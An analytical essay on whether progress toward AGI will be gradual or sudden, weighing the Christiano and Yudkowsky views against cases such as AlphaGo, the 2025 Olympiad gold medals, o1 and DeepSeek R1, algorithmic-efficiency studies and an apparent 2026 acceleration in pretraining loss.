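If you give 200 such companies a 5% chance each, you should expect about ten to succeed. If none does, your estimates were too high. This is a good reason to be skeptical of any one person who claims to have found the neglected path to AGI. It is a weaker reason to doubt that such a path exists. If a thousand neglected ideas each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one works, so an investor could be right to turn down every one and still be surprised.

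Gradualists can reply that you should look at all startups together, including the failures. If startups as a group earned far more than other investments, anyone with money could profit from valuable secrets by funding them. If they earn only a normal return for the risk, the market is working roughly as it should. But investors can earn normal returns on average even when one company changes its industry overnight. Actual progress can therefore be sudden even when expected progress is smooth, and people would have to live with the actual progress, including a sudden AGI if one arrived.

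The ideas behind the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin fall somewhere between a secret and a path that everybody knows. Langley knew that powered flight was possible, and Chaum knew that people might want digital cash. *Timing Technology*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that people are often surprisingly good at foreseeing which technologies are possible and desirable, but much worse at foreseeing when. Those who try too early nearly always fail, and somebody else gets rich later. This partly supports Christiano's view, because failed attempts show everyone else what is coming. But failures can also drive investors away just before the idea starts to work.

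### How crowded was the field?

Christiano's answer relies on a contrast between crowded fields, where progress is smooth, and neglected ones, where it can jump. But whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. In 1903 few people were working on powered airplanes, but many more were working on flight, including balloons and airships, and a huge number were working on transport. In 2008 few people were designing currencies without a central issuer, but payments were an enormous business.

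A critic in the online debate therefore worried that the theory could explain any outcome. If a small group suddenly reached AGI by a new method, a gradualist could say afterward that the jump was to be expected because many people were working on AI but few on that method. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the choice of measure. He says that anyone who looks hard enough can surely find a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, such as one comparing destruction with the spending of the whole arms industry.

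One reply is that the theory's predictions should depend on how broadly a field is defined. Progress is jumpy in a narrow field, which has few people and few discoveries, and smoother in a broad one, which averages over many narrow fields. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't help if one narrow field can overturn the rest. By Christiano's estimate, the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of spending on munitions, yet it produced the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, even if progress in munitions as a whole was smooth.

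A better reply is to choose beforehand a measure of something people already pay for. Christiano says that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, then improve faster and overtake it. Cars were unreliable alternatives to horses for years before they became the obvious choice. In a large field, he thinks, people usually notice the newcomer and invest heavily well before it wins, whereas in a small field nobody notices until it does. This version can be wrong, because a newcomer might go straight from obscurity to beating the best existing product on a measure that everyone was watching.

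The Flyer and Bitcoin both pass that test. In 1904 no traveler would have chosen the Flyer over a train, and in 2010 hardly any shop would have accepted Bitcoin. The critic's objection is therefore a serious problem for "the field was uncrowded" as an explanation after the fact, but much less of a problem for the prediction that a new technology will be visibly second-rate for a while.

Gradualists still can't say how long that period will last. By Bensinger's argument about the bomb, we can infer little about the first AGI from the weakness of the first airplane. AI could also spread faster than Bitcoin did. Anyone could copy Bitcoin's software on the first day, but it spread slowly, largely because people had to hear about it, trust it and start using it. An AI that people had to adopt in the same way would presumably also take years to spread, but Yudkowsky is thinking of one that can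 act without waiting for customers.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether AI has already had its first flight. According to Nate Soares, Christiano thinks it has. On this view, AI's counterpart to the Flyer was AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for recognizing images, and the field has since been going through the kind of slow work that turned airplanes into an industry. Yudkowsky thinks that large insights are still missing and that AI that is general in the way humans are hasn't yet had its first flight. He says that earlier machines didn't fly and then one did, and he doesn't think people in 1903 could have predicted the Flyer by studying the history of travel.

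## AlphaGo and contest mathematics: fast gains where little had been spent

AI also has an example of a small team leaping ahead. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first computer program to beat a professional at the board game Go without a handicap, winning all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

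Yudkowsky groups AlphaGo with the Wright Flyer, as a prototype that came from a thinly funded part of a huge field. Christiano thinks AlphaGo is what you should expect when a large company starts spending on a problem that had attracted very little money.

### How large the jump was

Elo ratings measure players' strength at Go, as at chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting a result. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. With a gap of 1,200 points, the weaker player wins about one game in a thousand.

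DeepMind (2017) gives approximate ratings for its own Go programs and for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. The last column below converts each gain into years of progress at the earlier rate, which Christiano estimates was about 200 points a year.

| Program | Played in | Elo rating | Years of earlier progress above Crazy Stone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | 1,900 | 0 |
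| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,100 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,700 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | early 2017 | 4,800 | 14.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | over 5,000 | more than 15 |

More than half of the gain came after the first victory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo, which used one kind of neural network to suggest moves and another to judge who was winning, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only from its own games. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo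 Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, which had needed several months of training and far more hardware.

The date when programs passed the best humans was less surprising. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted that it would take four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade. Just before the match with Lee, when the victory over Fan was already public, forecasts on two sites put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65%. AlphaGo beat the best humans about when a simple extrapolation predicted a program would, but its successors then surpassed them by much more than the trend implied.

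### How much of it was money

Christiano says there had been "extremely little investment" in playing better Go. This is broadly right, but for some programmers computer Go was a full-time job. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a few amateurs wrote the early programs, more and more programmers worked on them full time from about 1990, and teams gradually became more common. Large companies started working on Go around 2016, or a little earlier in private.

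AlphaGo still had far more resources than other Go programs. Its 2016 paper has 20 authors, while Facebook had one or two people on its own Go program. At an event in November 2014, the older programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo played Fan on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. More hardware alone could raise the same AlphaGo software's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. A good part of the first 1,200-point jump may therefore have come from the hardware, although the older programs never ran on so many processors.

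In September 2021, Christiano tried to adjust the later and larger jump. He said that DeepMind's ratings put its strongest Go system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and a little more because ratings from a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate. This left seven to nine years, though his best guess overall was about ten. He had first called it a jump of "a few years", and he accepted that ten was a lot more.

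Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked a flattering measure in hindsight. Christiano had first measured progress in stones, the units of Go handicaps, and Yudkowsky thought that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was a much bigger leap than a few stones suggested. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. His final estimate used Elo points anyway, and it came out larger.

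AlphaGo Zero needed less hardware to play than the version that beat Lee, so spending on that hardware can't explain its strength, though spending on training might. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those two systems, or about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much computing, even compared with that trend, that researchers who study training costs sometimes treat them as outliers.

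But money bought little in Go until the right ideas existed. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly improved the programs, according to computer-go.info. Then a new search method, introduced in 2006, let programs make good use of many processors at once. Neural networks gave them another large boost from late 2014. If Google had spent the same money in 2003, it would presumably have got much less. So I think the claim that the jump followed a sudden increase in spending is true but incomplete, because DeepMind was also early to combine ideas that had only recently become available.

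### Could it happen with AGI?

In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested that doubling the hardware is worth roughly a year of progress. On that assumption, a ten-year jump takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the previous spending.

A thousandfold increase in spending is easy in a small field, where somebody can go from $100,000 to $100 million. In a field that already spends $100 billion a year, it would cost $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the whole world. Christiano expects AGI to come from a field where spending is already large, so that nobody can pull far ahead just by being the first to spend seriously.

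Yudkowsky answers that the money can be in the wrong part of the field. In 2015 companies were already investing billions in better software, but he says no other medium-sized team with a big company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Someone who notices an approach that gets only $100,000 can raise its funding a thousandfold without adding much to the field's total. We therefore can't tell from the field's total spending whether the approach that leads to AGI will be neglected. Go, however, was an easy problem to neglect because almost nobody stood to earn much from a better program.

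Chess had attracted much more effort than Go, and its record is smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, or a little over five by AI Impacts' other estimate. Christiano would predict this contrast between the games, although two games are a small sample.

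*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero, a single DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and beat a leading program at each. Older chess programs were so specialized that adapting them to anything else took a great deal of human work. Yudkowsky points out that DeepMind was aiming for generality rather than the strongest possible chess. If generality matters most for AGI, a smooth graph of chess ratings could fail to show the important change.

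The same disagreement came up in November 2021 over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as much practice as the best comparable system. Yudkowsky at first thought that this, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of present-day AI. Christiano replied that few people worked on this benchmark, and that its record had already been improving by a factor of perhaps two to four each year. He said he would have been really surprised if the paper had been crucial to building useful robots, because large, well-funded teams were working on those.

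In that reply, he at least said what would count against his view, namely big applications of AI that come from a clever insight in an uncrowded area. He wanted to specify how big and how uncrowded. AlphaGo was a huge achievement, but it wasn't a big application in this sense.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of late 2021 looking for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before any takeoff. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

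Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those contests. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a related challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039.

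The stake was one "bit" of credibility, a factor of two, with no money involved. Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano did, so anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should, in principle, trust Yudkowsky twice as much if it happened. If it didn't, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later withdrew this as advice to other people because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

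A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought that winning gold would be much easier for an AI than solving the hardest problem. Some years have several problems that suit machines, and the AI had four chances. He estimated that a specialized program might score 35 of 42 points on the 2015 problems and still be nowhere near solving the sixth.

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI announced its result on July 19, and Google followed two days later (Willison, 2025). *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. They worked within the time limits and without tools or internet access.

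The terms of the bet were somewhat unclear. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page on the bet, explains that the two men had spoken at different times of an AI existing by the end of 2025 and of one existing before that year's contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had won, although he too had initially thought an AI gold was unlikely. Christiano's more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, held up in these results.

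### A weak test of the market argument

Christiano had written down in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take it as a sign that progress depended more on engineering effort, and on whether people chose to make it, than on slow, smooth scaling. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened, he would change his estimates in the same direction but by less.

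These are substantial changes, but he also said that the bet had little to do with whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether investors spend heavily on economically important ones. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic impact, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. No company would lose sales by waiting another year to win a medal, so his market argument allowed for a sudden jump here. For the same reason, slow progress wouldn't have been much evidence for his view.

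Prizes of this kind do attract some people. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the investor recalls seeing IMO gold on the slides when OpenAI came looking for money in 2021. OpenAI included it to show what AI might become, rather than as a product with customers.

Even so, weaker versions came first. In 2024 Google DeepMind won a silver medal by solving four of the six problems with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Willison explains that people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, one model read the problems in ordinary language and solved five in the time allowed. The improvement was larger than one extra problem, because the 2025 model also needed much less time and help.

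Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged the five solved problems to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth to be much harder than anything AI had managed. Five problems happened to be just enough for gold. If the fifth had been slightly harder, the same models might have taken silver and Christiano might have won. The result is therefore better evidence that AI was improving quickly at mathematics than that its ability jumped in July 2025.

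OpenAI announced a result so new that many of its own researchers had not expected it. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, had thought in his first week at the company that gold in 2025 was really unlikely. But Google reached the same score on the same problems with a somewhat different approach, so neither company had a secret technique that put it a year ahead.

### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

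Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems were too easy to show differences between the best models.

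A percentage is an awkward measure of a gain like this because it can't go above 100. If we instead treat every problem as an opponent of the same strength, the odds of winning rose from 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, a gain of roughly 1,150 Elo points. The gap between Crazy Stone and the first AlphaGo was about 1,200 points. The comparison is loose, since the problems aren't equally hard and Epoch AI had revised the set in the meantime, but by this measure the gain was enormous.

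Was it the sort of gain that Yudkowsky expects? In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a conversation from September 2021, Carl Shulman had named a sign to look for. He would believe he was in Yudkowsky's world if graphs of AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, suddenly bent because of one local discovery, and without a matching increase in spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such bends were more likely on his view than on Christiano's. (Shulman accepted Christiano's account of AlphaGo, and had bet on it to beat Lee partly because DeepMind was spending so much more than anyone before it.)

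Two scores 14 months apart can't show whether the rate of progress changed, and AI companies were rapidly raising their spending over the same period. The gain may also have come from several discoveries, which many groups shared. So the mathematics results fit the first half of Shulman's description, very fast progress, but they don't establish the second half.

The mathematics models also differ from AlphaGo in where the money went. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI emphasized that its Olympiad model was not specific to the IMO and relied on general-purpose techniques. Google used a version of Gemini, its general model, with some advice on Olympiad problems added to its instructions. Both companies were already selling weaker general models. According to Willison, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that it would not release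 anything as good at mathematics as its experimental model for several months. GPT-6 Astra, which mastered Tier 4 a year later, is also a general model that people can buy for other work.

I think the outcome therefore fits Christiano's theory better than it fits his forecast. He had looked at how little people were spending on theorem proving, but the spending that mattered was on language models. The winning systems came from the busiest part of AI, where he expects the important progress, and customers could buy weaker related models first. But those customers were paying for general usefulness, and few needed a model that could do research mathematics. Yudkowsky can reasonably reply that a general system might gain a more dangerous skill in the same way, within a year or so, without anyone having sold a weaker version of that skill.

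## Language models: how much came from money and how much from ideas

In Nate Soares's summary of the 2021 debate, Christiano thought people already had nearly all the insights AGI needs and mainly had to scale them up, while Yudkowsky thought major insights were still missing. In a 2026 RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still count the limits of current approaches among the main points that divide forecasters. They add that people in the same organizations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

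Language models are a good test of the two views because they have had both new ideas and enormous spending. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever worked.

### Three ideas and their imitators

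Yudkowsky's examples of a "secret sauce" included transformers as the key to text prediction. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published this neural network design in June 2017. Many earlier language programs used a network called an LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer relates every word directly to the others, so during training the chips can process a whole passage at once. The first version was a clear improvement, but only at a narrow task. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by about two points on a 100-point scale.

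The next idea was a "scaling law" that a team at OpenAI found in January 2020. A language model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. The loss was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cut it by about 11%. The relationship held across a more than millionfold range of computing power. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows what to pay for, because a developer could now estimate how much a larger budget would reduce the loss.

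Developers could not tell from the scaling law which skills a model would gain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The third idea was to train models to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad team, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

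| Idea | First major version | Computing for the main training run | A rival's version | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Google's translator, June 2017 | about $1,000 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Scaling laws | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | roughly $5 million | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 15 months |
| Step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1 preview, September 2024 | unpublished | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

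The first gap makes the transformer look harder to copy than it was, since Google published both the design and the code. The $1,000 is what it would have cost to rent eight chips for three and a half days. It leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but even with those included, the project was tiny compared with what came of it.

The transformer is awkward for Christiano's view. In 2021 he said he would be surprised if a sum spent on research produced something worth far more than that sum, though a tenfold return in a hand-picked success wouldn't surprise him. The transformer eventually returned vastly more than ten times its cost. He can answer that the 2017 version was worth little by itself, and that the rest of the value took years of further work and billions of dollars. Yudkowsky can answer that the same billions would have bought much less without the idea. Both answers seem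 right, so it matters how much less the money would have bought.

### How long o1's lead lasted

OpenAI didn't publish its method for training o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, so o1 is a better test of secrecy than the transformer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 scored about as well as o1 on the same mathematics exam. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and explained its training method. It charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

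DeepSeek used a fairly simple method: it took problems with answers that a computer could check, had its language model write many attempts at each, and strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. In one experiment, R1-Zero, it skipped the usual step of first showing the model worked examples. The score on the mathematics exam still rose from about 16% to 71%, and the model learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning.

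DeepSeek later said that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000. It had already spent about $5.6 million on the final training run of the language model R1 was built on, and more on the research leading up to that run. Other companies could therefore copy the reasoning training cheaply, but only if they had already paid for a strong language model.

Four months is probably too short an estimate of OpenAI's lead, because the company had the idea before it had the product. News reports described an internal project called Q\*, apparently an early stage of this work, in November 2023. Counting from then, the lead was about 14 months. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Even a rival that didn't copy would have learned from o1's release that the approach worked. Even so, the secret lasted about a year at most once the work was good enough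 to attract attention. This case fits Carl Shulman's estimate that leaders in advanced technology are months to a few years ahead.

A laboratory can match the leader's product without matching its pace, however. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist looks at an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The best scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the speed-up was at OpenAI. Anthropic, one of its main rivals, had no such change until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Many people credit that later change to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may have been the same reasoning idea, applied on a large scale a year later. If so, a rich and capable laboratory took about a year to get the full benefit of a publicly known method. The data are sparse, and nostalgebraist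 presents this explanation as a question.

The change in 2024 is also hard to credit to a single idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning and used more computing for each answer, and models began writing out their reasoning. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on conditions like these.

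The reasoning work showed that a company could make large gains without improving its pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, the successor to o1, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

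Christiano suggested in 2021 measuring progress by picking a task and tracking how much computing it takes. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything important.

One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later tried to find out where this gain came from.

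The researchers started with a small modern transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the method for tracking word order or the procedure for adjusting the network. They measured how each change affected the computing needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but in this test it was 7.9 times as efficient.

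The researchers then trained networks of different sizes and found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target for the loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. When the researchers returned all the later improvements to their 2017 versions, the transformer became less efficient by about the same factor at every size, so those improvements didn't become more valuable with scale.

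Altogether they could account for a gain of 3,360 times by 2023:

| Source of the gain | Times more efficient |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 |
| Using more data and fewer parameters for a given budget | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 |

The first two sources make up 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The second source was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the 2020 scaling law. Following the 2020 law meant making models too large and training them on too little text.

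The transformer, one idea from a small team, mattered more than everything else put together, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But it became valuable gradually. It was worth a factor of 8 in small experiments and 352 at the largest budgets, which developers took years to reach. Somebody watching the results from year to year would have seen steady improvement, much of it caused by spending.

If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, and companies had meanwhile built their huge data centers to train LSTMs, the first company to try it could have gone from a small experiment to a full-sized model within months. It could have gained as much as if it had multiplied its computing by several hundred. Christiano's best reason to think such a jump unlikely is that people usually find ideas like this while budgets are still small.

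These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. The estimate for the correction also assumes that developers had been following the faulty law, which isn't clear for many models. Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in training data out of the total because they considered the existing estimates too uncertain.

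In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much better data and better models each improved training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

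The period Patel and Han study starts after the transformer, so it shows how progress happens between large ideas. Most of that progress came from collecting more text and filtering it better, which a company can speed up by hiring more people and running more tests. They warn that data quality probably matters less for large models, and that many model improvements mainly served to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't capture.

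The computing used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade as the estimated 22,000-fold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for about three-fifths of the combined progress and better methods for two-fifths. If the 22,000 is ten times too high, as one critic has argued, computing accounts for about two-thirds. However, some of the growth in computing came from cheaper chips rather than larger budgets. The two contributions are also hard to separate, because most of the gain from better methods would have been unavailable to anyone without the computing.

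This also matters for the intelligence explosion, because if new methods pay off only at larger scales, AI that produced ideas without getting more chips would gain less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and budgets don't grow enough in that time to inflate the measured progress much.

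### How fast the money arrived

In September 2021 Christiano estimated that around $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected investment to reach trillions of dollars by the time AI was transforming the world.

Christiano said that a leap from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year would move him toward Yudkowsky's view. That hasn't happened. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent very roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend about $650 billion that year. This is growth of around 60% a year. These figures aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, because they include warehouses and the computers that serve customers but leave out researchers' salaries. They still suggest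 that he was right about the direction and rough size.

The computing used to train notable models grew faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1 times a year, which means that it doubled about every six months. Christiano's argument about financing in 2018 also imagined a developer spending half as much six months earlier. In computing, if not in dollars, the industry has followed his example closely, and at each stage somebody did build the smaller model first. (What customers paid for those models is a separate question.)

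### The acceleration of 2026

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers track how well a program predicts data. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data.

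The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text before seeing it, averaged over a long text. A perfect predictor would score zero.

Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, using code from the company that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

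From scaling laws alone, we would instead expect the loss to fall more and more slowly if computing grows at a steady rate. On a curve like the one from 2020, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing than the last.

Christiano said in 2021 that he expected progress in machine learning to become smoother as the field grew. A sevenfold change of pace at one of the field's richest companies looks like evidence against that prediction.

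The old rate may have been the unusual one, though. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had stored up, and then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

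If gw is right, the right comparison is with OpenAI's average pace rather than its slowest. Together, the two fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026. The recent rate is about three times that, which is still fast, but catching up after a delay could explain much of it.

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that pretraining hardly changed during the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training. The post also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that the test used a small amount of text, and the company changed how it divides text into pieces during that period, which can affect the score. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that these problems explain the pattern.

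Pretraining loss also misses much of what customers notice. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the 2020 scaling law, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models got much better at mathematics and programming while their loss barely changed. When one source of progress stalled, another took over, as Christiano would expect in a field where many people are looking for improvements. His prediction is therefore less accurate for pretraining loss than for the models' usefulness, which is what he mainly meant to predict. Still, he would have to accept that a leading company can make no progress on its central technique for two years and then make several years' worth in a few months.

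### Continuity, and a different kind of AI

Google DeepMind explicitly assumes gradual progress in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing and research effort increase relatively gradually. Rohin Shah, the first author, had defended a similar view in the 2021 debate.

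If AI improves without large jumps, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistakes before the next one. They can also plan for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, and leave planning for more powerful systems until later. Shah and colleagues think it very likely that developers would have failed to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, but they say that AI progress doesn't appear to be that discontinuous.

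This assumption is weaker than Christiano's claim because it doesn't limit how much can happen in a year. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and start a runaway feedback loop, in which the inputs grow explosively. Ten generations of models could then arrive in a few months, and the assumption would still hold if each was only slightly better than the last, but Christiano's test for a slow takeoff could fail.

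The acceleration of 2026 is compatible with continuity. If OpenAI applied two years of research and a large reserve of computing power within a few months, we should expect a large gain in a short time. But outsiders can't see how much unused research a company has stored up, so the assumption of continuity is hard for them to check.

The transformer is a harder case. If a company with a huge data center had discovered it late, the results would have improved sharply with little change in the inputs. The assumption therefore depends on nobody finding an equally important idea when large amounts of computing power are available to exploit it.

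Steven Byrnes expects such an idea to lead to the brain-like AI he described in June 2025, which would be of little use until shortly before it became superhuman. Yudkowsky said something similar in 2021. He thought that with a textbook from the future, five person-years of work would be enough to build an AI that improves itself explosively, and that the textbook would say to throw GPT-3 away and start again. Rob Bensinger used 2026 as his example of a year in which a neglected part of machine learning might lead to AGI and show that the mainstream had been on a very different path.

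DeepMind's plan and Byrnes's forecast conflict less directly than they seem to. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to models that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, and say they assume the current approach, broadly interpreted. Language models' smooth progress so far is good evidence about the next language model, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody will invent a different approach.

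The history of the transformer fits half of Byrnes's forecast, because a small group found a powerful idea cheaply and published it for anyone to use. But the transformer was useful at once, and even tiny versions beat the LSTMs people were already using. Byrnes doesn't expect the next idea to be useful so early, because the kind of AI he forecasts would not start by imitating human writing. Even R1-Zero, which improved by trial and error, started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text and could solve 16% of the exam.

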